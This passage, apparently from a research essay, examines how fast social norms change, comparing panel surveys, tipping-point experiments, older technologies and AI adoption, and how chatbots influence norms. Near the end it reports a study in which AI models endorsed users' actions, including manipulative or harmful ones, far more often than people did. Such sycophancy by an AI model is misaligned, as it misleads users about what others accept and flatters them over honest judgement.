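The best way to tell persuasion from replacement is to interview the same people repeatedly. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) examined 183 questions on attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. It interviewed some respondents three times, at two-year intervals, between 2006 and 2014.

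Their test depends on the third interview. Suppose someone changes their answer between the first interview and the second. If they really changed their mind, their third answer should match the second. If they misread the question or were in an odd mood, their third answer is as likely to match the first as the second. One question was whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews. By chance alone, about 129 of them would have given their new answer again in the third interview. The actual number was 147, an excess of 18 people, or less than 1% of the sample.

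On most of the 183 questions, fewer than 1% of people made a lasting change in two years, and the share never exceeded 5%. If 1% of adults changed their minds in two years, all in the same direction, a norm would move by half a point a year. Approval of online dating rose more than twice as fast. Kiley and Vaisey found no sign of lasting change on 40% of the questions, including many about race, gender and civil liberties.

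However, Kiley and Vaisey's method is poor at detecting the kind of change that matters most here, a shift of the whole population towards one end of a scale. Their statistical model absorbs such a shift into a constant and does not count it as people changing their minds. They conclude that replacement was the main reason for growing support for legal marijuana. Yet in the General Social Survey, that support rose from about a third of adults in 2006 to about half in 2014, roughly two points a year. Replacement alone cannot change opinion that fast, so many people must have changed their minds over the same period.

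Other sociologists doubt that adults are so fixed. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) uses six longer-running panels and allows for continuing change after major life transitions. A later paper, *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, argues that the two sides reach such different conclusions because they asked whether people change and neglected how much.

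Most questions in these panels are about things respondents had known about since childhood, whereas nobody over 40 in 2005 had grown up with an opinion of dating websites. People form a first opinion more easily than they abandon an old one, which may be why norms about new devices can briefly change faster than norms about race or gender. Kiley and Vaisey also found that changes lasted better when something in a person's surroundings supported them, such as a new circle of friends at church or a gun in the house. A location-sharing setting that stays on until someone turns it off may support a change in the same way.

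### Tipping points

Replacement is gradual, but a norm that passes a tipping point may collapse within months. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea with 194 people in ten online groups.

In each round, players paired off at random, and both partners typed a name for a face shown on screen. They earned money if the names matched and lost some if they didn't. Players saw only their partner's choice and did not know how large the group was. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name.

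In five groups the confederates made up less than 25% of the players, and on average only 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups the confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and a majority adopted the new name every time. Where the confederates made up 25% to 27%, between 72% and 100% of the others adopted it. One pair of groups differed by a single confederate, and a majority adopted the new name only in the group with the extra confederate.

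A simple model explains why the change is so abrupt. Each player remembers about the last twelve partners and picks the name that would have matched more of them. If 15% of a player's partners use the new name, the chance that at least seven of the twelve used it is about 0.07%. If 25% use it, the chance is about 1.4%, twenty times higher. Each player who switches then makes the others more likely to switch.

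Centola and colleagues stress that the 25% threshold is not universal. Their model predicts a higher threshold when people have longer memories, though still well below half. Their players also had no attachment to the old name, and nobody gained by using a different name from everyone else, so the experiment tested what Bicchieri calls a convention. Social norms, such as keeping phones off the dinner table, are harder to change or to maintain because people have reasons both to follow them and to break them.

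We also can't compare the 25% with approval in a survey. More than a quarter of Americans have accepted phones in restaurants since 2000, but opinion has not tipped. The confederates used the new name every time, even when it lost them money, whereas a diner who accepts phones may still put theirs away if a companion frowns. Some of the people who object to phones are probably committed too.

### Laws

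A law can change everyone's expectations on a single date. Leibo and colleagues argue that new norms can arise either through gradual cultural evolution or through deliberate acts of institutions, such as court rulings. Their evidence includes a 2019 study by Ofosu and colleagues of anti-gay bias in the United States. Bias was already falling before states legalised same-sex marriage, and it fell about twice as fast afterwards in states that had acted themselves. Bias rose in states where same-sex marriage became legal only through the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling. A law may therefore speed up a change that is already under way locally, but provoke resistance elsewhere.

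The technology cases are less encouraging for legislators. Support for school phone bans grew fastest before most of the new rules took effect, and most Australian children who used social media kept using it after the ban.

### Three older technologies

If newer technologies change norms faster, the car, the contraceptive pill and in vitro fertilisation (IVF, in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body) should have changed them more slowly than phones and dating sites did. The last row is a comparison case with no new device.

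| Norm | Dates | Change | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians must give way to cars, US | about 1920–30 | No polls | Unknown |
| Approval of premarital sex, US | Mid-1960s to mid-1970s | Up 20 to 30 points | +2 to +3 |
| Premarital sex "not wrong at all", US | Early 1970s to 2010–12 | 29% to 58% | +0.8 |
| Approval of IVF for infertile couples, Australia | 1981–2001 | 77% to 86% | +0.4 |
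| Support for same-sex marriage, US | 1996–2015 | 27% to 60% | +1.7 |

**The car.** In *Fighting Traffic* (2008), the historian Peter Norton describes how Americans stopped thinking of the street as a place for walking and playing. In the 1910s, most people in cities blamed the driver when a car hit someone. The number of cars grew from about 8 million in 1920 to 23 million in 1930, and thousands of pedestrians died each year, many of them children. In 1923, more than 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition for a device that would limit every car in the city to 25 miles an hour.

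Car dealers and motoring clubs campaigned against the petition, and voters rejected it. The industry then worked to shift the blame to pedestrians. "Jay" was slang for a country bumpkin, so calling someone a jaywalker was itself a sanction. Los Angeles adopted strict pedestrian rules in 1925, and by 1928 they were the basis of a national model ordinance.

Nobody polled Americans on whether pedestrians should give way to cars, because modern opinion polling began only in the 1930s. The percentages here are therefore guesses, but if the share who thought so rose from 25% to 75% in ten years, the rate was five points a year. That is faster than any change in the first table with a record of at least ten years. Ordinances and slogans are better evidence of what organised motorists wanted than of what pedestrians accepted. People went on crossing where they liked, and New York City legalised jaywalking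 in 2024.

American regulators approved the first contraceptive pill in 1960. *Attitudes Towards Sexual Permissiveness* (Smith, 1992) found that approval of premarital sex rose 20 to 30 percentage points between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s, after no rise in the few earlier polls. That is two to three points a year, at least as fast as approval of online dating grew forty years later. The change was too fast to come only from younger generations replacing older ones, so many adults must have changed their minds.

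*The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) credits the pill with transforming norms about premarital sex, but the pill cannot have been the only cause. Approval was already rising in the mid-1960s, and many single women had trouble getting the pill before 1972, when the Supreme Court established unmarried people's right to contraception. Practice was ahead of approval here too. Of American women born between 1939 and 1948, 53% had had sex before marriage by the age of 25. In the early 1970s, when the youngest of them reached that age, only 29% of adults called premarital sex "not wrong at all".

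The change then slowed. In the General Social Survey, approval grew by one percentage point a year from 1972 to 1982 and was flat for the rest of the decade. Attitudes to other sexual behaviour hardened, probably because of AIDS. Smith reports that in Gallup's polls, support for legalising homosexual relations fell from about 44% before 1986 to 34% afterwards.

The share of adults who called premarital sex "always wrong" fell from 32.0% in the 1970s to 26.2% in the early 1990s. Smith also calculated that the share would have risen to 34.0% if the mix of birth cohorts had stayed as it was in the 1970s. The replacement of older cohorts by younger ones therefore produced the whole decline, while people of a given generation became slightly stricter. *Changes in American Adults' Sexual Behavior and Attitudes, 1972-2012* (2015) likewise attributes the forty-year trend mainly to differences between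 generations.

The first baby conceived by IVF, Louise Brown, was born in England on 25 July 1978. *Pandora's Baby*, Weber's review of a history of IVF, describes a drastic turnaround in American opinion. In a 1969 poll, more than half of adults thought such methods were "against God's will", but in 1978, 60% thought IVF should be available.

Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee* attributes the first figure to Harris and the second to Gallup, though Weber treats them as results of the same poll. Harris's question also covered artificial insemination and surrogate motherhood, whereas Gallup asked whether people opposed IVF because it was "not natural" or favoured it because it would help couples who could not otherwise have a child (Kiefer, *Gallup Brain*, 2003). Someone could think IVF was against God's will and still want it to be available to others. Without a matching question from before the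 birth, we cannot calculate how much opinion moved.

The Center for Genetics and Society, a group critical of some genetic technologies, denies that public opinion reversed and says the public's first reaction was fascination and approval. It objects to commentators using the supposed reversal to argue that people will get used to cloning and "designer babies". The Conversation also notes that the hostile press coverage in 1978 did not represent public opinion.

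The approval had conditions. Harris surveyed 1,501 women about IVF in August 1978, according to an ethics board of HEW, then the US health department. Of these women, 85% thought couples who could not otherwise have children should have the option of IVF, but 63% wanted it kept out of standard practice until researchers had tested whether it caused birth defects. Only 24% wanted it available immediately.

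Approval of IVF has grown slowly since 1978, when 60% of Americans favoured it. Illinois Baptist reports that 82% told Gallup in May 2024 that it was morally acceptable. That would be a rise of about half a point a year, though the two polls asked different questions. Australian pollsters, who asked the same question fourteen times over twenty years, found a similar rate. Widespread use usually comes before majority approval, but most Americans approved of IVF when only one child had been born through it.

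### A fast change without a device

Support for same-sex marriage is the usual example of a norm that changed very quickly. In Gallup's polls it rose from 27% in 1996 to 60% in May 2015, a month before the Supreme Court legalised such marriages nationwide. That is 1.7 percentage points a year, close to the 1.9 for approval of online dating. In both cases, the odds of support grew by about 8% a year. Support for same-sex marriage kept growing at nearly the same rate after the ruling, reached 71% in 2022 and then levelled off.

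A norm can evidently change this fast without a new technology. The internet may have helped the cause of same-sex marriage, but people didn't need a new device to form an opinion about it. Kiley and Vaisey found lasting changes of mind on all six of their study's questions about gay rights, which they connect with the attention the issue received and with political leaders changing sides. School phone bans have had similar attention and support from politicians in both parties. That may explain the bans' rapid spread better than the newness of smartphones does.

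None of this supports the idea that newer technologies change norms faster. Approval of premarital sex changed as fast in the decade after the pill arrived as approval of phones on buses or of online dating did later. There are too few cases to rule out some acceleration, and we have no polling on the car, the best-known case.

### The technologies that changed no norms

The cases are also a biased sample. People write about phones and dating sites because those technologies spread and norms changed around them. They rarely study products that failed and left norms unchanged.

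Google began selling Glass, spectacles with a small screen and a camera, to early users in 2013 for $1,500. Some bars banned it, and people called its wearers "Glassholes" because they might be filming. Google stopped selling that version in January 2015. The norm against filming strangers seems to have contributed to its failure, along with the price and the lack of obvious uses. But the norm may not keep people from adopting camera glasses permanently, because Meta has since sold millions of pairs that look much like ordinary glasses.

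A product can also survive without winning acceptance. Rahwan and colleagues point out that public mistrust of genetically modified food has lasted for 30 years, and that many people still oppose it absolutely. They also describe how online tracking changed society because norms did not adapt to it. Companies collected vast amounts of personal data, and people failed to develop habits and rules that would have protected their privacy.

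Leaving out technologies that shift no norms inflates the expected speed of change. Suppose three of ten new technologies each shift a norm by two points a year and the other seven shift nothing. Someone who studies only those three will predict two points a year for the next technology, but the average for all ten is 0.6.

Choosing which norms to study for a single technology can introduce the same bias. Approval of phones rose by an average of 1.1 points a year across the three public settings in the first table. That is less than half the rate for public transport, the figure someone looking for a dramatic change would quote.

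## Whether past rates are a guide to norms about using AI

People are still working out the rules for using AI. A student may wonder whether a chatbot can plan her essay, and a journalist whether to tell readers that one summarised the story. Someone trying to predict how soon such questions will have settled answers can argue from precedent:

1. Earlier technologies changed norms at rates we know.
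2. AI resembles those technologies in the ways that matter.
3. People are adopting AI at least as fast as they adopted the others.
4. Norms about AI use will therefore change at least as fast.

The known rates vary too much to give a single forecast. Norms and practices that researchers tracked for six years or longer changed by zero to 2.5 points a year, and researchers rarely studied technologies that changed no norms. "At least as fast" could therefore mean hardly any change.

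The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that norms change faster when people adopt a technology faster. Phones and dating sites give this little support. Approval of phones in restaurants barely changed while ownership rose sharply, and approval of online dating rose for years while use stayed flat. Record adoption of AI would not settle how fast norms about it will change, so it is worth checking how they have changed so far.

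### How quickly people took up AI

*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports an Elon University survey of 1,505 American adults, conducted between 14 and 18 May 2026. It found that 65% had used a language model such as ChatGPT in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025, a rise of about ten points a year.

A yearly survey by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford University, gives lower figures. The institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that weekly use in the United States rose from 31% in 2024 to 36% in mid-2025. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports 49% in the latest survey. Elon's figure is 16 points higher, but both surveys show use growing at a similar speed. American use grew by about 11 points a year between the institute's last two surveys.

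Across the six countries in all three of the institute's surveys (Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, Britain and the United States), weekly use rose from 18% to 34% to 51%. fg-zettelkasten's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), a set of research notes on the latest survey, puts daily use at 7%, 16% and 28%.

OpenAI counts users worldwide. According to Tech.eu, ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a total of 1.2 billion weekly users, which may include people who use only its other products.

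Whether AI use has spread faster than earlier technologies depends on the comparison. The Reuters Institute estimates that internet use took about three years to grow as much as AI use did between 2024 and 2025. Simon writes that AI has also spread faster than smartphones did in the United States. But the share of Americans who got directions or local information on a phone also grew by 11 points a year between 2011 and 2013. Phone directions and chatbots both spread through devices that many people already owned, whereas the early internet required a computer and a connection. AI passes the test of being adopted "at least as fast", but the comparison with the internet exaggerates its lead.

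People have also taken up some uses of AI much faster than others. Simon reports that 38% of people had used AI to get information in the past week, up from 11% in 2024, but 9% had used it for news, up from 3%. Two-thirds had not used an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, and 14% had used one for a real task. Press Gazette reports a different survey in which weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% worldwide between 2025 and 2026, but did not rise in Britain or the United States. If each use has its own norm, the overall figure of 65% is a poor guide to how common any particular practice is.

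Many people also encounter AI without choosing to. In the 2026 survey, 57% had seen AI-generated answers or summaries in the past week, often because a search engine had put them above the usual links. Seeing AI this often may lead people to expect that everyone uses it, but it is little evidence that they approve of it, just as Facebook's default settings were little evidence of what users thought about privacy.

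### Use has grown faster than approval

Pew Research Center asked Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2023 and again in autumn 2024 whether it is acceptable for students to use ChatGPT for three kinds of schoolwork. The share who thought it acceptable for researching new topics rose from 47% to 54%, which looks like rapid change.

But Pew asked the question only of teenagers who had heard of ChatGPT, so the share of *all* teenagers who approve rises as more of them hear of it. The share who had heard of it grew from 68% to 78%. Even if 69% of those teenagers had approved both times, the share of all teenagers who approve would have risen from 47% to 54%.

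The table below gives Pew Research Center (2025) figures, which cover only teenagers who had heard of ChatGPT, and the Reuters Institute's results on how comfortable people are with AI in news. *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports the 2026 figures for the two kinds of AI-made news. The figure for human-made news is from fg-zettelkasten.

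| Measure | Earlier survey | Later survey | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US teenagers who had heard of ChatGPT** | **Autumn 2023** | **Autumn 2024** | |
| Have used it for schoolwork | 19% | 34% | about +15 |
| Acceptable for researching new topics | 69% | 68% | −1 |
| Acceptable for solving maths problems | 39% | 37% | −2 |
| Acceptable for writing essays | 20% | 23% | +3 |
| **Adults in several countries** | **Mid-2025** | **Aug–Sept 2026** | |
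| Use AI weekly | 34% | 51% | about +14 |
| Comfortable with news made entirely by AI | 12% | 12% | 0 |
| Comfortable with news made mostly by AI, with human oversight | 21% | 19% | about −2 |
| Comfortable with news made entirely by people | 62% | 67% | about +4 |

Teenagers' use of ChatGPT for schoolwork grew by 15 percentage points in a year, while none of the three approval figures changed by more than the margin of error. The two groups of teenagers differed slightly, because about an eighth of those questioned in 2024 would not have heard of ChatGPT a year earlier, but this barely affects the comparison. Even if only half of these newcomers accepted using ChatGPT for research, approval among the rest in 2024 would have been about 71%, close to the 69% of 2023.

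Comfort with AI-made news did not grow either. Weekly users may well be more comfortable with it than other people, but that would not show that using AI made them so. If weekly use made a person 20 percentage points more likely to be comfortable with news made entirely by AI, the growth in weekly use from 18% to 51% would have raised average comfort by almost seven points since 2024, but according to fg-zettelkasten it has been stable.

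Comfort with news made by people has meanwhile risen, from 58% in 2024 to 62% and then to 67% in 2026. The 2026 survey added Australia, Finland and Norway, which may account for some of the latest increase. If the rise is real, people may be coming to value human work more as AI spreads, and using precedent to predict only the speed of change would miss its direction. Comfort is also a loose measure of a norm. A reader who expects mistakes in AI-made news may be uneasy about it without thinking the editor has broken a rule.

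Both comparisons cover little more than a year. If approval had risen as fast as it did for online dating, 1.9 points a year, it would have gained only about two points, and the Reuters Institute treats differences of two points or less as meaningless. The three-point rise in approval of AI-written essays, if real, is faster than that pace. So these surveys are strong evidence that approval has not risen as fast as use, but they cannot show whether norms are changing at an ordinary pace or not at all.

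Pew's next survey of teenagers, in autumn 2025, does not extend the series because the questions changed. In *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) found that 54% of teenagers had used chatbots for schoolwork, but the question was no longer about ChatGPT alone. They also asked parents, instead of teenagers, which uses they would accept. Courthouse News reports that McClain expects Pew to track which uses become more or less acceptable to teenagers and their parents.

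### Rules that people want and do not trust

Other surveys of norms about AI use each cover only one date, so they can't show how fast norms are changing, but they do show how much people disagree. McClain and colleagues found that 79% of the parents they surveyed would be fine with their teenager using a chatbot to search for information, 58% to get help with schoolwork, and only 18% to get emotional support or advice. Between 11% and 23% were unsure, depending on the use.

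Professionals also disagree. Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Is it Okay to Use Generative AI in Sociological Research?*, asked sociologists about 19 practices, from reviewing literature to peer review. Only 5% rejected all of them. But 40% thought it unacceptable to have AI generate the outline of an article, even if the author discloses it, while 34% thought it acceptable without disclosure. A sociologist who uses AI this way can't know whether a colleague who found out would object.

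Sociologists agree much more about disclosure, since 82% want journals to require a statement on AI use. But only 22% trust such statements. In Bicchieri's terms, many of them seem to have the normative expectation that authors ought to disclose, but not the empirical expectation that authors do. A rule that people support but don't expect others to follow is fragile, because an honest author may conclude that honesty puts only her at a disadvantage.

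The suspicion may be justified. Cawley (2026), in *Half of adults admit they would publish work created mainly by AI*, reports that half of adults would publish such work without disclosing the use of AI, though they believe other people should disclose it. The question was hypothetical, so the true share could be higher or lower. In the Elon survey, 39% of people who use language models said they sometimes feel they are cheating. They use the models even though they evidently think some rule applies to them.

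In autumn 2025, 59% of teenagers told Pew that students at their school use chatbots to cheat at least somewhat often. Among those who had used chatbots for schoolwork, 76% said so. If Bicchieri is right about norms that people break in private, the rule against AI-written essays should be in danger now that the breaches are widely known. But in 2024, most teenagers who had heard of ChatGPT still disapproved of such essays.

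### School bans

Formal rules may matter more for AI than they did for phones, because people can disapprove only of behavior they notice. A phone at the dinner table is easy to see, but an AI-written paragraph may look like any other.

New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest US school districts, announced bans on student use of generative AI in September 2026. According to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026), New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students. The bans came less than four years after ChatGPT's release. By comparison, Florida passed the first state law on phones in schools sixteen years after the first iPhone, though many schools had restricted phones long before.

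The bans show that institutions can act quickly, but they don't show what pupils or parents think, or whether pupils will comply. Most parents of teenagers accepted chatbots for schoolwork a year earlier, although New York's ban applies mostly to younger children. Most Australian children who used social media kept using it after a national ban, and a school has even less control over a chatbot that a pupil opens at home.

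### The case for slow change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that AI will transform society only as fast as people and organisations can change. Regulation, professional norms, organisational inertia and political opposition delay AI's effects. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years.

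In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI belongs with earlier technologies. They call it "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, so it could still have enormous effects. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to use past rates, including the slow ones, as a guide.

Kapoor and colleagues write about society as a whole and treat norms as one of the things that slow AI down. But their argument extends to norms about AI use, because institutions set many of them. Teachers decide what counts as cheating, and journals decide what authors must disclose. Many students can use chatbots at home without changing what their schools permit.

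The flat approval figures fit this view, as does the variation between countries in Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). Between 2024 and 2025, Indonesians came to agree more with several statements about AI, while trust and excitement fell in some other countries. People in these countries could use many of the same products, so local conditions probably explain part of the difference, though AI may also have spread faster in some places.

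The view fits private behaviour less well. Half the adults in six countries started using AI within four years, and many felt they were cheating when they used it. Professional norms may restrain newspapers and hospitals, but they have done little to stop individuals from using free chatbots to meet deadlines.

### The case for fast change

One reason to expect norms to change faster this time is that many people have not made up their minds. In 2024, 23% of the teenagers who had heard of ChatGPT were unsure whether it was acceptable to use it for essays, and 27% were unsure about maths problems. If they come to accept these uses, approval could rise quickly without anyone who now objects changing their mind. But the undecided could equally well come to object, and their number did not shrink during the one year for which Pew has figures.

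AI is also entering many activities at once. Someone may use the same chatbot for a school essay, a love letter and a tax form, and getting used to it for one may make it seem acceptable for the others. The surveys show little sign of this so far. People judge these uses separately, much as they did with buses and cinemas. In 2025, 55% were comfortable with journalists using AI to correct spelling and grammar, but only 19% with artificial presenters or authors. If the breadth of AI's uses has an effect, it may only be that many separate norms change at different speeds.

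The clearest difference from earlier technologies is that AI can talk with people, including about how it should be used. A student can ask a chatbot whether letting it write her introduction counts as cheating, and the answer may affect what she thinks is allowed. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, about a fifth of people had used AI for advice, and 76% of them trusted it. A developer can change such advice for millions of people at once by changing how its model answers, much as Facebook changed what strangers could see.

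That gives AI a way to change norms about its own use that phones and dating sites lacked. A chatbot that tells students to follow their teacher's policy would strengthen the institution's rule, while one that treats AI drafting as routine would weaken it.

The technology also keeps changing. In 2023 "using ChatGPT for an essay" usually meant pasting in text from a chat window. By 2026 it could mean handing an agent the whole assignment, including the research. People who accept the first may object to the second, so approval could fall even though nobody has become stricter. Older survey questions about "using a mobile phone" have the same problem.

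### Observations that would separate the two views

Pew could help test whether past rates apply to norms about AI by repeating its 2024 question in the same words. That year, 23% of teenagers who had heard of ChatGPT thought it acceptable for writing essays. By autumn 2027, the share would reach about 29% at the pace of online dating, or 44% at seven points a year, the recent pace of support for all-day phone bans. A sample of about a thousand teenagers would be large enough to distinguish these two outcomes from each other and from no change.

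Speed alone would not identify the cause of a change in opinion, because institutions can also act fast, as New York and Los Angeles did. The timing and location of the change would reveal more. Researchers could compare pupils in districts that banned AI with pupils in similar districts that did not. If opinion shifts mainly where the rules changed, and soon afterwards, institutions are determining how fast it changes. If approval rises by the same amount in both kinds of district as pupils use AI more, exposure matters more than the rules. The comparison would require data on what pupils thought before the bans, and more pupils from each district than a national sample like Pew's contains.

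A similar test is to compare countries. AI use for news grew between 2024 and 2025 mainly in Japan and Argentina, so if use changes norms, comfort with AI-made news should rise there first. People in both countries are already more positive about AI than Europeans and Americans. They may have been more positive before they started using it, so the change in each country's comfort matters more than the level.

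The share of sociologists who trust disclosure statements, 22%, is the figure to watch. If journals make these statements compulsory and trust then rises, the journals will have created the expectation that was missing. If more sociologists come to accept undisclosed AI use despite the requirement, practice will have shaped the norm more than the rule did.

Pollsters could also ask teenagers how many of their classmates accept AI-written essays, and compare the answers with what the classmates say. If teenagers overestimate how strict their classmates are, as the Oregon landlords did with one another, the norm against AI-written essays could collapse within a school year, even without new technology or rules. If they judge their classmates correctly, the norm will probably last until many of them change their minds.

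## How AI use changes norms that are not about AI

Phones changed manners by making new acts possible, such as taking a call at dinner. AI systems do the same, but they can also tell people what is polite, fair or normal. They may therefore change norms that have nothing to do with AI, such as how people turn down a wedding invitation.

AI use could change norms that are not about AI in four ways. First, a chatbot makes *new acts* possible. An invited guest can give it orders at midnight without saying please or thank you, and may become more brusque with people as a result. Second, she can ask its *advice* on whether declining by text message is rude. Third, it can *draft* the refusal for her. Fourth, her email program may set a *default* by placing under the invitation a ready-made refusal that most guests then click.

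### Habits picked up from machines

People don't have to be polite to a chatbot, and Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, suggest that they carry habits from these conversations into their dealings with one another, which the paper calls "norm leakage". The clearest evidence they cite comes from experiments by Tey and colleagues with 1,261 participants. All the participants interacted with GPT-4, but the researchers told some that it was an AI and others that it was a person called Alex. Those told it was an AI used more demanding language and afterwards judged an unrelated person's work more harshly.

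The difference in harshness was 0.24 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random member of the AI group would be harsher than a random member of the Alex group about 57% of the time. This comparison alone doesn't show whether the AI label made people harsher or Alex made them gentler. It also measures conduct soon after one encounter, when people may still have been in a brisk mood.

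Gu and colleagues also cite a study that bears more directly on norms because it concerns sanctions. Zhang and colleagues found that people treated unfairly by an AI were less willing to punish an unrelated human wrongdoer. Gu and colleagues say nobody yet knows how long such effects last or how large they are in daily life.

Machines that don't talk can also have this kind of effect. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes an experiment by Shirado and colleagues in which pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles and had to make concessions to each other. Automatic braking and steering affected how much the drivers reciprocated each other's concessions. A test of driving performance alone would have missed this effect.

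### Advice and judgement

The longest-lasting effect is on belief in conspiracy theories. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a study by Costello and colleagues (2024) in which brief dialogues with an AI reduced strongly held conspiracy beliefs by 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents 64.4% of the time when it had basic demographic information about the person it was addressing.

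Whether it is rude to decline a wedding invitation by text message depends on what other people think, unlike the claims of a conspiracy theory, which evidence can refute. A chatbot that replies "most people would be fine with that" is therefore telling the guest what to expect of others. If she believes it, one of the two beliefs that sustain a norm has changed, even if her own preference hasn't.

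Chatbots' answers about what other people would accept may lean towards approval. Gu and colleagues cite research in which eleven AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human respondents did, including when users described manipulative or harmful behaviour. Someone who relies on chatbots to learn what others would accept could therefore think others are more lenient than they really are.

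*A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) cites a study by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), who found that ChatGPT's moral advice was inconsistent but still influenced users' judgement. Inconsistent advice is less likely to create a norm because it pushes people in different directions. Making a chatbot more consistent would remove this obstacle to its advice becoming a norm.

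*AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the drop in such beliefs did not depend on whether participants thought the AI was a machine or a human. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT persuaded them less if they had first read a short message saying it was biased against their party. Chatbots may therefore have less influence over norms that divide the parties than over norms that don't, such as table manners.

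### Drafted words

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in their posts, which 500 independent judges assessed, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

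A later, larger study included two experiments with 2,582 participants, on topics such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*). Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, even among people who did not accept the suggested text. Most participants did not notice the bias, and warning them about it made little difference. Both studies measured attitudes just after the writing task, so they don't show whether the shift lasted.

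*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could judge only those the assistant suggested. A guest whose assistant suggests three excuses may pick an honest one and never think of offering to visit the couple later.

AI-drafted text can also affect people who read it but never use AI themselves. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines how this assistance changes readers' impressions of writers and their views. If many people send similar drafts, readers may conclude that this is how people now write, and even what they now think. Gu and colleagues cite evidence that AI assistance makes different users' ideas more alike, and that the similarity persists after they stop using it.

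### Defaults

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) tested AI summaries like those search engines display, on four publicly debated topics. People who read a summary reported attitudes, intentions and policy preferences closer to the stance it took than people who saw no summary. Placing the summary at the top of the page instead of the middle strengthened the effect on attitudes, but not on intentions or policy preferences.

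This experiment shows that placement matters, but it doesn't show that a default can make a practice common. Facebook's redesign, which made many students' home towns public again, is better evidence of this. An AI system that suggests the same reply to millions of people could similarly affect how they write to one another.

### From opinions to expectations

Most of these experiments measure what individuals think, write or do, not what they expect of one another. If an assistant persuaded every member of a club that late replies are rude, but each member thought the others still didn't mind, nobody would feel entitled to complain about a late reply.

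To test for a change in a norm, researchers would have to assign whole groups, such as clubs or office teams, to different versions of an assistant. One version might encourage members of half the groups to answer messages the same day, while the other would not raise the subject. Before the experiment and for several months afterwards, everyone would report how quickly they reply and how quickly they think people ought to. They would also guess how the other members had answered. A study in the AEA RCT Registry pays bonuses for accurate guesses about peers, though the guesses are about their use of AI. Researchers could measure sanctions using stories about a member who replied late, as researchers among the Turkana did using stories about cowardly warriors.

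The best sign of a new norm would be a change among members who never used the assistant. If they also came to expect same-day replies, the rule would have spread beyond the people the AI advised. The researchers could then remove the advice and see whether the expectation lasted.

No published experiment appears to have done all this. The closest is *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026), which measured both of the expectations in Bicchieri's definition. Each of its 977 American participants saw 20 coins worth ten cents each. One coin vanished every second, and participants could press a button at any time to keep the rest. The rule was to wait until a minus sign became a plus, which took 12 seconds and cost them $1.20. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it harmed no one.

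When participants were told the rule came from ChatGPT, 64.3% followed it, compared with 63.9% when they were told it came from another participant in online studies. With groups this size, the true difference could still be up to about six points either way. Both groups also had largely the same beliefs about what others would do and approve of, and people who expected more compliance complied more. ChatGPT thus seems able to set a rule about as well as a stranger can. But a stranger has little authority, the rule applied to a single task, and it did not have to replace an existing norm.

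In *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change*, Feng, Song and colleagues (2025) tested group pressure by having 29 people each talk with five AI agents about donating to a children's charity. Average donations rose from $0.23 to $1.04 when the agents had identities like the participant's own, and from $0.16 to $0.38 when they did not. One participant said, "I felt if others are doing it, I should do the same." The "others" were the agents, which also argued for donating, so their arguments may have mattered as much as their example. The experiment was a single session of about half an hour.

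*Tailored to you* (2026) followed people over time and asked about norms before and after, but those norms were about chatbots. The Oxford Internet Institute's *The social effects of AI interaction* describes a more relevant project, on whether prolonged AI use changes what people expect of other humans.

### Conventions among machines

Groups of AI agents can develop shared rules without any people involved. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) put 24 copies of a language model in a game much like the one Centola and colleagues used with people. Two agents at a time each chose one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw only its own last five rounds, and the instructions did not mention a wider group. With all four models tested, the whole group settled on one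 letter.

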